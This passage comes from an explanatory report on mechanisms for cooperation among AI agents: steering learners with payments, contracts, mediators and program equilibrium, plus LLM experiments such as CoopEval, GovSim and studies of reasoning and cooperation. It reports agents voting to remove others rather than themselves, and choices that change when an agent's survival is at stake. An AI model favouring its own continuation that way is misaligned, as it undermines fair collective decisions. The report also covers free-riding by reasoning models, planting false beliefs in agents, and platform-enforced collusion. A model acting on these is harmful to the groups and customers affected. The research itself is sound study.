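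No-regret learners can still settle in a bad equilibrium. If two hunters both chase hares for 100 rounds, each earns 300. Either would have earned nothing by hunting stag alone, so neither has any regret.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask whether a steerer can move such learners to a better equilibrium at little cost. The steerer knows the game and a limit on how fast the players' regret can grow, but not how they learn. After each round, it sees what everyone did and may pay them. It aims to keep the players at the target equilibrium nearly all the time while its average payment per round shrinks toward zero.

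The steerer pays each player a small bonus for making the target move, and compensates anyone who makes it when another player does not. In the stag hunt, it could pay 3 to any hunter who goes after the stag alone, plus a bonus α to anyone who hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns at least α more than hunting hare, whatever the other hunter does. Each round spent hunting hare therefore adds at least α to a hunter's regret, so a hunter with little regret can't have hunted hare in many rounds.

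| Average regret per round | Bonus α | Share of rounds spent hunting hare | Average payment to each hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | at most 10% | at most 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | at most 1% | at most 0.04 |

A large bonus costs more, but a small one leaves more rounds in which one player hunts hare and the steerer has to compensate the other. The best balance is an α near the square root of the average regret. With common learning rules, average regret falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so the second row takes 10,000 times as many rounds as the first. Zhang and colleagues show that the average payment generally falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

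The total payment therefore keeps growing, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough. Suppose the players keep returning to a bad equilibrium. To make it unattractive, the steerer has to offer a combined payment of more than half a unit for some other combination of moves. The players can make those moves, collect the money and return to the bad equilibrium. A steerer with a budget of B can afford fewer than 2B such rounds. The players' total regret stays bounded, so their average regret still vanishes, even though they spend almost every round in the bad equilibrium.

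Steering also depends on how much the steerer can see. In games with several moves, it may see only the moves players made, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. It may then have few chances to reward the right choice, so each reward has to be large. Zhang and colleagues prove that steering can fail in such games if the payment in any one round has a fixed cap. If the cap can rise over time, steering works, but halving the average payment takes about 256 times as many rounds.

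If the best equilibrium requires players to choose at random, payments alone may not steer them to it. A steerer who also recommends a move to each player, much as a traffic light does, can reach that equilibrium and correlated equilibria too.

The average payment can shrink to zero only because the target is already an equilibrium. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) covers targets that need not be equilibria. Two players repeatedly decide whether to invest, without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The steerer knows, and can send public signals as well as pay. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that for some targets, even signals combined with shrinking payments are not enough, so the steerer has to keep paying a constant amount. In the original ten-party example, that amount is the 35 per round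 calculated above. Well-chosen information before the first round can still make the players reach the target sooner.

### Learning what the parties want

If a steerer does not know the parties' payoffs, raising the payment for complying until a party switches may not work, because learners respond to the whole history of payments, not just the latest one. A party that has recently done much better than it would have by sticking to any single option can behave almost any way it likes for a long time before it has any regret.

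Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, found a way around this. The steerer keeps adjusting its payments to lower the party's total reward, while the party tries to raise it. They reach a balance when the payments offset the differences between the party's options. In the ten-party example, the payment for complying would settle at 3.5 more than the payment for defecting, so the average payments reveal how much more the party gains by defecting than by complying. With several parties, the steerer uses private signals to study them one at a time.

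Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The number of rounds also grows with the number of possible combinations of moves, which is 1,024 for ten parties with two options each and over a million for twenty. Zhang and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, so the method suits small groups, or games with a simple structure that the steerer already knows. Once the steerer has learned the payoffs, it can steer about as well in the long run as if it had known them from the start. It may then keep paying if it gains more from the parties' behaviour than it pays.

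This guarantee applies only to parties with little regret. A far-sighted party might accept some regret now and act as though complying were very costly, hoping for larger payments later. Soviet factory managers held back production for a similar reason.

Later work combines learning and steering in one process. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) does this for choices along a continuous scale, such as how many hours to spend on testing, and its method tolerates noisy measurements. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the approach to a class of games in which current choices change the situation players face later.

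### Steering through beliefs

A coordinator can also change what a party expects to get without paying it. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025), a coordinator picks a target and gives each player a *conjecture*, a belief about how the other players' choices depend on that player's own. Each player then makes the choice that would be best if its conjecture were true.

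Suppose two developers each choose an amount of safety work, x. Each unit of work adds 1 to both developers' payoffs, but a developer that does x units lowers its own payoff by x². Each does best by choosing x = 0.5, whatever the other does, and both get 0.75. If both chose 1, both would get 1. A coordinator could tell each developer that the other will match whatever it does. A developer that believes this expects to get 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. If both believe it, both choose 1, and each sees that the other has matched it.

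But the belief is true only at the target. If one developer dropped to 0.5, the other would stay at 1, and the first would get 1.25. The first would learn that the other does not match it and that it gains by doing less. The main design by Morri and colleagues requires only that conjectures be right at the target, though they also propose a stricter version based on how the others would actually respond.

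Researchers in Saudi Arabia corrected a false belief, which gave people better information. If a coordinator instead plants a convenient false belief, it works only until somebody tests it, and the coordinator may then find it hard to persuade the group of anything else. Planting false beliefs is safer with machines that a single operator controls, because their task depends more on dividing up a calculation than on having accurate information about one another.

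### Contracts

A contract can get both players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, which an outsider could do only by paying in every round. For example, the two players might agree that if only one of them defects, the defector pays the other 2.

| | Column complies | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row complies** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Complying now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make complying the better choice, and nobody pays anything if both comply.

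A proof in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a contract that works for groups of any size. Each party that complies collects a fixed amount from every other party. In the ten-party example, 0.4 is enough, because a party that complies then collects 3.6 from the other nine, which is more than the 3.5 it loses by complying. If all ten comply, each receives 3.6 and pays 3.6, so the payments cancel out. An outsider would have to spend 35 to get the same result.

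A contract works only if someone can establish who defected and collect from them. The parties also need a means of payment that both value. Tewolde and colleagues give the counterexample of an object with sentimental value, which is worth less to the recipient than to the giver.

Each party also has to accept the contract. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not follow if each player commits to side payments without the other's agreement. In the ten-party example, the contract should take effect only if all ten accept it, for the same reason as the pledge described earlier.

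### Mediators

A *mediator* is a third party that announces a rule and then follows it when moving for players who delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could announce that it will comply for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The table gives Row's payoffs.

| Row's choice | Column delegates | Column complies | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
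| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Comply** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

For Row, delegating is never worse than either other choice, and it is better than both when Column delegates too. But if both players defect without delegating, neither gains by being the only one to delegate, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Players must let a mediator control their moves and trust it to follow its rule, but the mediator does not have to collect money or punish anyone. Drivers do something similar when they let a navigation service choose their route.

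In a larger group of ten parties, if the mediator complies on their behalf only when all ten delegate, a single party that stays out leaves everyone with 0. If the mediator instead complies for the nine that delegate, the tenth does better by staying out.

### Programs that read one another

If the players are programs, they may be able to make their choices depend directly on one another. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program complies if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program defects, so neither player gains by switching.

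This program is fragile, because one different space or variable name would make it defect against a program with the same logic. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld described a program that doesn't depend on matching text. With a small probability ε, it complies outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move. Two such programs simulate each other until one complies outright, and that move passes back up the chain, so both comply. Against a program that always defects, it complies only with probability ε. The defector averages 1 + 2ε, less than 2 if ε is below one half.

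These schemes require each player to know that the program it reads is the one that will run, and that the program's owner can't override its choice. That may be feasible for short programs on a shared computer. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider a setting like this, where an administrator can inspect the algorithms that users submit. It is much harder for an agent based on a large language model, because reading the program reveals little about what the model will do. Two such agents could instead hand the decision to a short program that both can check, but somebody would still have to guarantee that the agents carry out its choice.

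### Four mechanisms and six agents

According to a theorem in *CoopEval*, contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can each sustain in equilibrium any outcome that is better for everyone than some equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this holds when the game is likely enough to continue. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict what actual agents will do.

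Tewolde and colleagues tested this with six LLM agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels. Every possible combination of agents played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed every round. There were four games:

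- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the first table in this report.
- The public goods game is the earlier common-pot game with three players, a stake of 1 and a pot that grows by half.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the higher seller gets the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other, so in equilibrium both name 2.
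- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second gets 20 by keeping everything.

In the repeated version, the same agents had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round, and they saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In the reputation version, agents met new partners each round and saw their partners' recent record. A fuller version also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. In the contract and mediator versions, each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, all of them voted, and the agents then played under the winning proposal if they accepted it.

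The next table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which agents that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
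| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism, every agent except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The researchers had told the models to maximise their own points, which in a single round means defecting, so the result doesn't show that the other models are selfish by nature. It does count against the idea that training models to reason makes them free ride, since Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected.

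Contracts did best overall, and their lead was greatest in the public goods game, the only one with three players. Agents accepted winning contracts more readily than they delegated to winning mediators. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest, and a single refusal could prevent cooperation.

In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models' proposals met this standard only 50 to 67 percent of the time, and Claude's did 83 percent of the time. Voting made up for many of the failures, because a group needs only one good proposal that its members can recognise.

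A careless agent can also lose a lot under contracts. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points each player gets from full cooperation. Both averages varied widely between runs, but they illustrate a risk that doesn't exist with mediators, which can't move points between agents.

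### Why changing partners made cooperation harder

Repetition worked well in the two-player prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Under reputation, agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as a good reputation rule might require. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A good record therefore brought an agent no benefit, and without that benefit a selfish agent has no reason to comply with a reputation system.

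Cooperation fell from 32 to 23 percent with the fuller record, which should have helped because a standing rule depends on it. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation also tended to be higher when agents saw fewer past rounds, and when the game was less likely to continue. The second result contradicts theory, which predicts that a shorter future makes defecting more attractive. The agents probably had trouble interpreting long records. Tewolde and colleagues left each agent to judge its partners for itself, so a system that labelled each agent as in good or bad standing might do better.

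### When success spreads

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population that started with equal shares of the six agents. Over 1,000 steps, agents that earned more than average became more common. Without a mechanism, the little cooperation there was disappeared, because cooperative agents like GPT-4o earned less than the defectors they met. With repetition, mediators or contracts, cooperation rose to between 99 and 100 percent.

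The same pressure had opposite effects because the mechanisms changed which behaviour earned a higher payoff. When a contract makes defecting unprofitable, an agent that defects anyway is making a mistake, and agents that make fewer mistakes replace it. Qwen's success in the public goods game depended on the kinds of agents around it. It had the second-highest payoff at the start, but fell to second from last once the mixture of agents changed.

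Under similar pressure, Selfish strategies took over the large groups that Willis and colleagues tested. The programs in those groups also met repeatedly but could not respond to a particular defector, so repetition alone is not enough in a large group. The comparison is not exact, though, because the groups in *CoopEval* had only two or three members, and nobody has shown that the same mechanisms would work as well with 64.

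The simulation also gave the population only six agents to choose from. Unlike the agents in Chassang's simulation, none of them could change its strategy to exploit a weak contract. Real developers and users would look for such weaknesses. The result shows that these mechanisms can reward cooperation among existing agents, but not that they would withstand agents designed to cheat them.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the agents gave. The most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, and hardly any agent mentioned social norms. The mechanisms made cooperation the profitable choice, and the agents recognised this. Judging by the baseline, they would presumably go back to defecting if the mechanisms stopped working.

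### Who would run them?

In the experiments, the software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rule perfectly. Deployed agents would need somebody to do this, most obviously the platform where they trade or work. A platform can see many of their actions, check who owns each agent, and hold money as security. Under the ten-party contract, a party that defects while the other nine comply owes a total of 3.6. If each party deposits that much before the round, the platform can enforce the contract without going to court.

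Enforcement is harder when the platform can't detect every defection. If it catches only a quarter of them, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 14, instead of 3.5, to keep complying worthwhile. Small firms may be unable to deposit that much. A platform can easily check whether an agent delivered a file or made a payment, but not whether a developer tested a system carefully. Owners could also abandon an agent that has lost its deposit and return with a new one, unless the platform ties each agent to a person or company.

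A mediator needs less information about past conduct, but it has more power. A platform that makes moves for thousands of agents could favour its own agents, and an attacker who controlled it could make them all defect at once. The platform should therefore publish its rule and keep a record that outsiders can check against what it did, so that parties who distrust one another do not have to take the platform on trust instead.

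Somebody also has to pay for enforcement. A platform could charge a fee, since each of the ten parties gains 5.5 from a contract that secures full compliance and would pay any smaller fee. A fee that everyone must pay to use the contract avoids second-order free riding, because the enforcer is paid for its work. But a platform that earns its income from fees has a reason to enforce any contract the parties will pay for, including a harmful one.

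Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Two sellers could keep prices high by using the contract in the table above, under which a seller that undercuts its rival must pay the rival 2. Courts would refuse to enforce such a contract, but a platform that held the sellers' deposits could enforce it. A public authority would therefore have to inspect the contracts and mediators that platforms run, and forbid those that harm people outside the group.

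## Agents that are moved by the principle itself

The agents in *CoopEval* complied because a contract or a mediator made it in their interest. A party that cares about the principle itself might comply without either, even in the last round or when nobody is watching. Altruism is the simplest such motive, and it can be enough to make the ten parties comply. Philosophers and economists have also described motives that depend on the principle rather than on sympathy for the other parties.

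### Four accounts of principled choice

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to become a *constrained maximiser*, who keeps a mutually beneficial agreement as long as they expect the other side to keep it too. A *straight maximiser* breaks the agreement whenever that pays. If each party can see which kind the other is, two constrained maximisers in the prisoner's dilemma comply and get 2 each, while a straight maximiser gets only 1 because nobody will comply with it. Gauthier's reason for being constrained is therefore self-interest. He rejected a rival argument that straight maximising is better for transparent agents, and *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) compares the two dispositions. Other critics accept that the constrained disposition pays but deny that this makes it rational to comply when the time comes,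 since defecting would then bring 3 instead of 2.

*Team reasoning*, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, replaces the question "What should I do?" with "What should we do?" Each party works out which combination of choices is best for the group, then does its part. In the stag hunt, someone reasoning individually can conclude only that they should hunt stag if the other hunter will. A team reasoner sees that hunting stag together is best, and so hunts stag. Bacharach and Sugden differ over what to do when partners may not reason this way. Bacharach's team reasoner takes that risk into account and does whatever is best for the team. If the team wants the highest total payoff, this reasoner complies in the prisoner's dilemma, because complying adds 1 to the total whatever the partner does. Sugden's team reasoner does its part only if it has reason to believe that the others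 will do theirs.

The economist John Roemer keeps the parties' preferences the same but changes how they choose. In a *Kantian equilibrium*, nobody would want everyone to change their choice in the same way. The two developers described earlier each did 0.5 units of safety work when they took the other's work as given. A developer could instead ask how much work it would like both to do. If both do x units, its payoff is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1, so it chooses 1 unit. A coordinator would have to plant a false belief to get the same result, but a developer that chooses this way doesn't need one.

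Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, change the preferences themselves. Their agent, *homo moralis*, gives each option the value

(1 − κ) × its payoff, given what the other does + κ × its payoff if the other did the same.

The weight κ runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for one that always does what would be best if everyone did it.

| Account | What the party asks | What differs from ordinary self-interest | Does it comply with a known defector in the prisoner's dilemma? |
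|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser** | Will the other keep the agreement? | Its disposition, which it adopts because it pays | No |
| **Team reasoner** | What is best for us? | Whose choice it considers | Bacharach's does, Sugden's does not |
| **Kantian optimiser** | What would I like everyone to do? | How it compares options | Yes |
| **Homo moralis** | What do I get now, and what would I get if everyone did this? | Its preferences | If κ is high enough |

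### How much weight is enough

The prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Homo moralis* values its two options there as follows:

| | If the other complies | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Complying** | 2(1 − κ) + 2κ = 2 | 0(1 − κ) + 2κ = 2κ |
| **Defecting** | 3(1 − κ) + 1κ = 3 − 2κ | 1(1 − κ) + 1κ = 1 |

In both columns, complying is at least as good as defecting when κ is at least one half. In the ten-party example, κ has to be at least 0.39, which is also the smallest discount factor that sustains compliance under grim trigger. Under grim trigger, the other nine actually stop complying after a defection, whereas *Homo moralis* only imagines that they would.

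An altruist also complies in this prisoner's dilemma if it values the other's payoff at least half as much as its own, but the two motives can lead to different choices in the stag hunt. If the other hunter is chasing hares, an altruist does the same, because hunting stag alone would help nobody. *Homo moralis* with a κ above three quarters still hunts stag and gets nothing.

Asking "What if everyone did this?" can also waste effort when a good rule gives the parties different tasks. In the earlier threshold example, only six parties need to comply to produce the benefit. If all ten compare everyone complying with everyone defecting, all ten comply, and four of them give up 4.5 each without adding to the benefit. They would do better to apply the question to the rule "comply if your name is on the list", with six names on the list.

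### When moral agents spread

Alger and Weibull asked which value of κ would last if agents with higher payoffs became more common and nobody could see anyone else's preferences. They found that the stable κ equals the *index of assortativity*, σ, which measures how much more often agents meet their own kind than they would by chance. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that evolution produces pure selfishness when agents meet at random, because σ is then 0.

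The prisoner's dilemma shows where the link comes from. Suppose some agents always comply and the rest always defect. Each meets its own kind with probability σ, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If x is the share of compliers,

a complier earns 2σ + 2x(1 − σ) on average, and a defector earns σ + (1 + 2x)(1 − σ).

The complier's advantage is 2σ − 1 for any value of x. Compliers therefore spread only if σ is above one half, which is also the value of κ at which *homo moralis* starts to comply. An agent whose κ equals σ complies in exactly those populations where compliers have the advantage.

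### Protection against exploitation

The main objection is that defectors exploit parties that comply on principle. When σ is 0, a party that always complies earns 1 less than a defector in the same population, however many compliers there are.

Gauthier's reply relies on recognition. He accepted that people are not transparent, but thought they could often tell what kind of person they were dealing with. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p and otherwise both defect. A straight maximiser fools a constrained one with probability q, and otherwise both defect. If constrained maximisers make up a share r of the population, they do better than straight maximisers when

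p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If agents moved by the principle make up half the population, they must recognise one another more than three times as often as they are fooled, and if they make up a tenth, more than eleven times as often. Recognition therefore protects an established group much better than a new one, and defectors have a strong incentive to imitate the signs these agents use to recognise one another.

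Agents that can choose their partners may create the assortment they need. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models agents that can see one another's labels but not their preferences. In every stable outcome, agents pair only with others who carry the same label. Types that favour their own kind and cooperate efficiently with each other continue to do well. If everyone can see who leaves a partner and how they behave afterwards, agents can also use that information to draw finer distinctions.

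A party can also make its compliance conditional. Suppose partners stay together for ten rounds. A conditional complier complies in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Two conditional compliers get 20 each, and two defectors get 10 each. When a conditional complier meets a defector, it gets 9 and the defector gets 12. Conditional compliers do better on average than defectors once they make up more than a ninth of the population. Against a defector, a conditional complier gets only 1 less than another defector would, but it still needs to meet enough other conditional compliers to make up for that loss.

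### GovSim and the question "What if everybody did that?"

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of whether groups of LLM agents could preserve a common resource. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what the others caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses. When the lake is full, each agent can safely take 10 tons a month. Two other versions have the same mathematics but involve sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

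A group passed if the resource lasted 12 months. Each model had 15 runs. GPT-4o passed in 53 percent of them, Claude 3 Opus in 47, GPT-4 Turbo in 40, Qwen-110B in 20 and GPT-4 in 7. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource within about a month. Without conversation, the best models overused the resource by 22 percent more. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the pass rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, although the others sometimes talked it into taking less.

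The researchers then tried *universalization*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and gave the amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated the lake version with a few runs per model and found a similar effect:

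| Model | Months survived, without the statement | Months survived, with it | Catch per agent, without (most possible: 120) | Catch per agent, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 33 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119 | 120 |

The statement gave the agents the safe catch limit as well as prompting moral reasoning, so the improvement can't be credited to moral reasoning alone. GPT-4o's agents had already sustained the fish population by taking much less than they safely could, and they caught more once they had the statement. A reminder to think of others is unlikely to have increased their catch, so at least part of the improvement came from knowing the limit. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the statement out of its own GovSim tests because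 it supplies reasoning that the agents should produce for themselves. A better test would present the moral question and the limit separately.

The scenario used to present a game also affects how agents behave. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the lake as a shared house where rubbish piles up, keeping the mathematics equivalent. Most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house livable for all 12 months. Some of their agents discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, though none had suggested this for fishing.

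Newer models still sometimes fail. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the lake where agents starve if they catch too little. The lake could feed everyone, yet the fish and at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in only 72.5 percent of runs. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the game is different and most of the models are smaller. All the universalization results above come from models released by the end of 2024.

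### Moral training and moral wording

In 2024, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi tried to build a moral motive into a small language model by training it on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with moral rewards in place of the game's own payoffs. One version lost points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Another earned the two players' combined payoff. The training could make a model give up a selfish strategy it had already learned, and some of the new behavior carried over to other simple games.

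The two rewards differ in how exploitable they make an agent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, complying always adds 1 to the combined payoff, so an agent rewarded for that payoff should comply even with a partner that always defects. An agent penalized for betrayal is a conditional complier, because it can defect without penalty against a partner that has just defected. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral constraints have encouraged cooperation in such studies but may also make models easier to exploit.

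A developer can also train a model toward a chosen κ. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish agent and *homo moralis* would each do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trains versions of GPT-4o to make those moves. It is harder to show that a model has learned a principle and not just the right moves in one game. *MoralReason* (2025) criticizes Tennant and colleagues on this point, since their test games closely resembled the training games.

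Without special training, models give uneven weight to moral considerations. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* puts models in social dilemmas where the most profitable move is unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating a user's privacy. The models did not consistently choose the ethical move, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. Their choices depended heavily on the type of game and on whether the agent's survival was at stake.

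Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would permanently remove one of them from the group. Between 2.5 and 91 percent of agents voted for their own removal, depending on a single sentence added to their instructions. The choice of sentence mattered most when fish were scarce. Seven of the eight models were also more likely to vote for a removal law they had written if it removed another agent, whereas an agent moved by the principle would vote the same way in either case. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85 percent of the time when they named another agent and 3 percent of the time when they named itself.

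### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports that models cooperate less when they reason before answering. In a single-round public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, with 100 trials of each game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated.

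| Developer | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary model | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning model | Public good, ordinary model | Public good, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

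In ten-round games, agents in groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points each, while those in groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents, whose contributions they shared, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings.

Reasoning does not make every model selfish, since it had little effect on Claude. A model that reasons about its own payoff should also be expected to defect in a single round, where defecting is the dominant strategy. The ten-round game is more worrying, because o1's free riding left everyone poorer, including o1.

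Tests on later models do not show a general decline in cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time, compared with 43 to 57 percent for three older models that did not reason. The newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. In a game where cooperating was the dominant strategy, they always cooperated, while the older models did so only about 60 percent of the time. The two generations differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

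Affonso (2026) offers a closer comparison in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and 38 games and includes two models both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 percent of the time in both versions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 percent with it. Most of these games were repeated, so a model that reasoned could find benefits in cooperating as well as in defecting. Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation without reasoning fell from 86 to 9 percent as its memory covered more of the game's history.

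In Affonso's data, a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its reasoning, size or generation did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that gap may reflect different opponents, since the largest models played only against scripted strategies while the smaller ones also played one another. But even among the smaller models, rates were as high as 57 percent, for Gemini 3 Flash.

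The last round is a good test of motive because a party has no future cooperation left to protect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first of ten rounds and never in the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Over whole games, Opus cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5 percent after a defection. This pattern looks like conditional compliance on principle, but Affonso could not rule out that the model had failed to reason about the last round, and tested each of the largest models only once per combination of game and opponent. In the test by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round and GPT-5.2 never did, so a partner who knows which model it faces can prepare for its last move.

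### Motives or incentives

Li and Shirado conclude that developers should build social intelligence into AI systems along with reasoning. Others doubt that good motives would last, because competition favours agents that earn more. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) treats markets as a form of evolution in which incentives determine which agents survive. In its experiment, agents earn money by answering arithmetic problems, and altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replace the instructions of agents that go bankrupt. The paper also warns that the behaviour such a process favours may be hard to predict, so relying on incentives alone is also risky.

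Alger and Weibull's result supports the doubters if agents meet at random, and selfish strategies took over the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. But selfishness can also harm selfish agents. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), an evolutionary simulation with LLM agents, those with selfish instructions saw other selfish agents as their most dangerous rivals and attacked them, while moral agents fought as a group. This is weak evidence for moral motives, because the instructions did not call for those attacks and a shrewder selfish agent would have formed alliances.

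Whether moral motives last depends largely on who selects the agents. If users choose agents by how much they earn, and agents can't choose whom they deal with, moral motives will probably erode. But developers decide how to train their models, and their choices can matter more than competition among users. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 to 1.5 percent over a few generations, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent. Both shifts may have been unintended, but they show how much training can raise or lower a model's cooperation.

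A group can combine motives and incentives, since even a weak motive reduces the fine needed to deter defection. With a κ of 0.2, a party in the ten-party example has only 1.7 to gain by defecting, instead of 3.5. A fine just above 1.7 is then enough to deter it, provided the fine doesn't weaken the motive, as the fines at the day-care centres seem to have done.

Moral motives can also support a harmful principle, because agents in the accounts above consider only the players when deciding what everyone should do. Two sellers with κ above one half would keep prices high without a contract or the threat of a price war, since each would consider what would happen if both undercut. They would act differently only if they also gave weight to their customers' losses.

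## Models and experiments on racing in AI development

Whether AI developers need fines, contracts or only reassurance depends on which game they are playing. People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is every developer's dominant strategy. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this description and traces it to the argument that if we don't build it, they will. Researchers have tested whether the description is right with formal models and, more recently, with experiments in which people and language models play a racing game. Most of the formal models concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

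### Speed against safety

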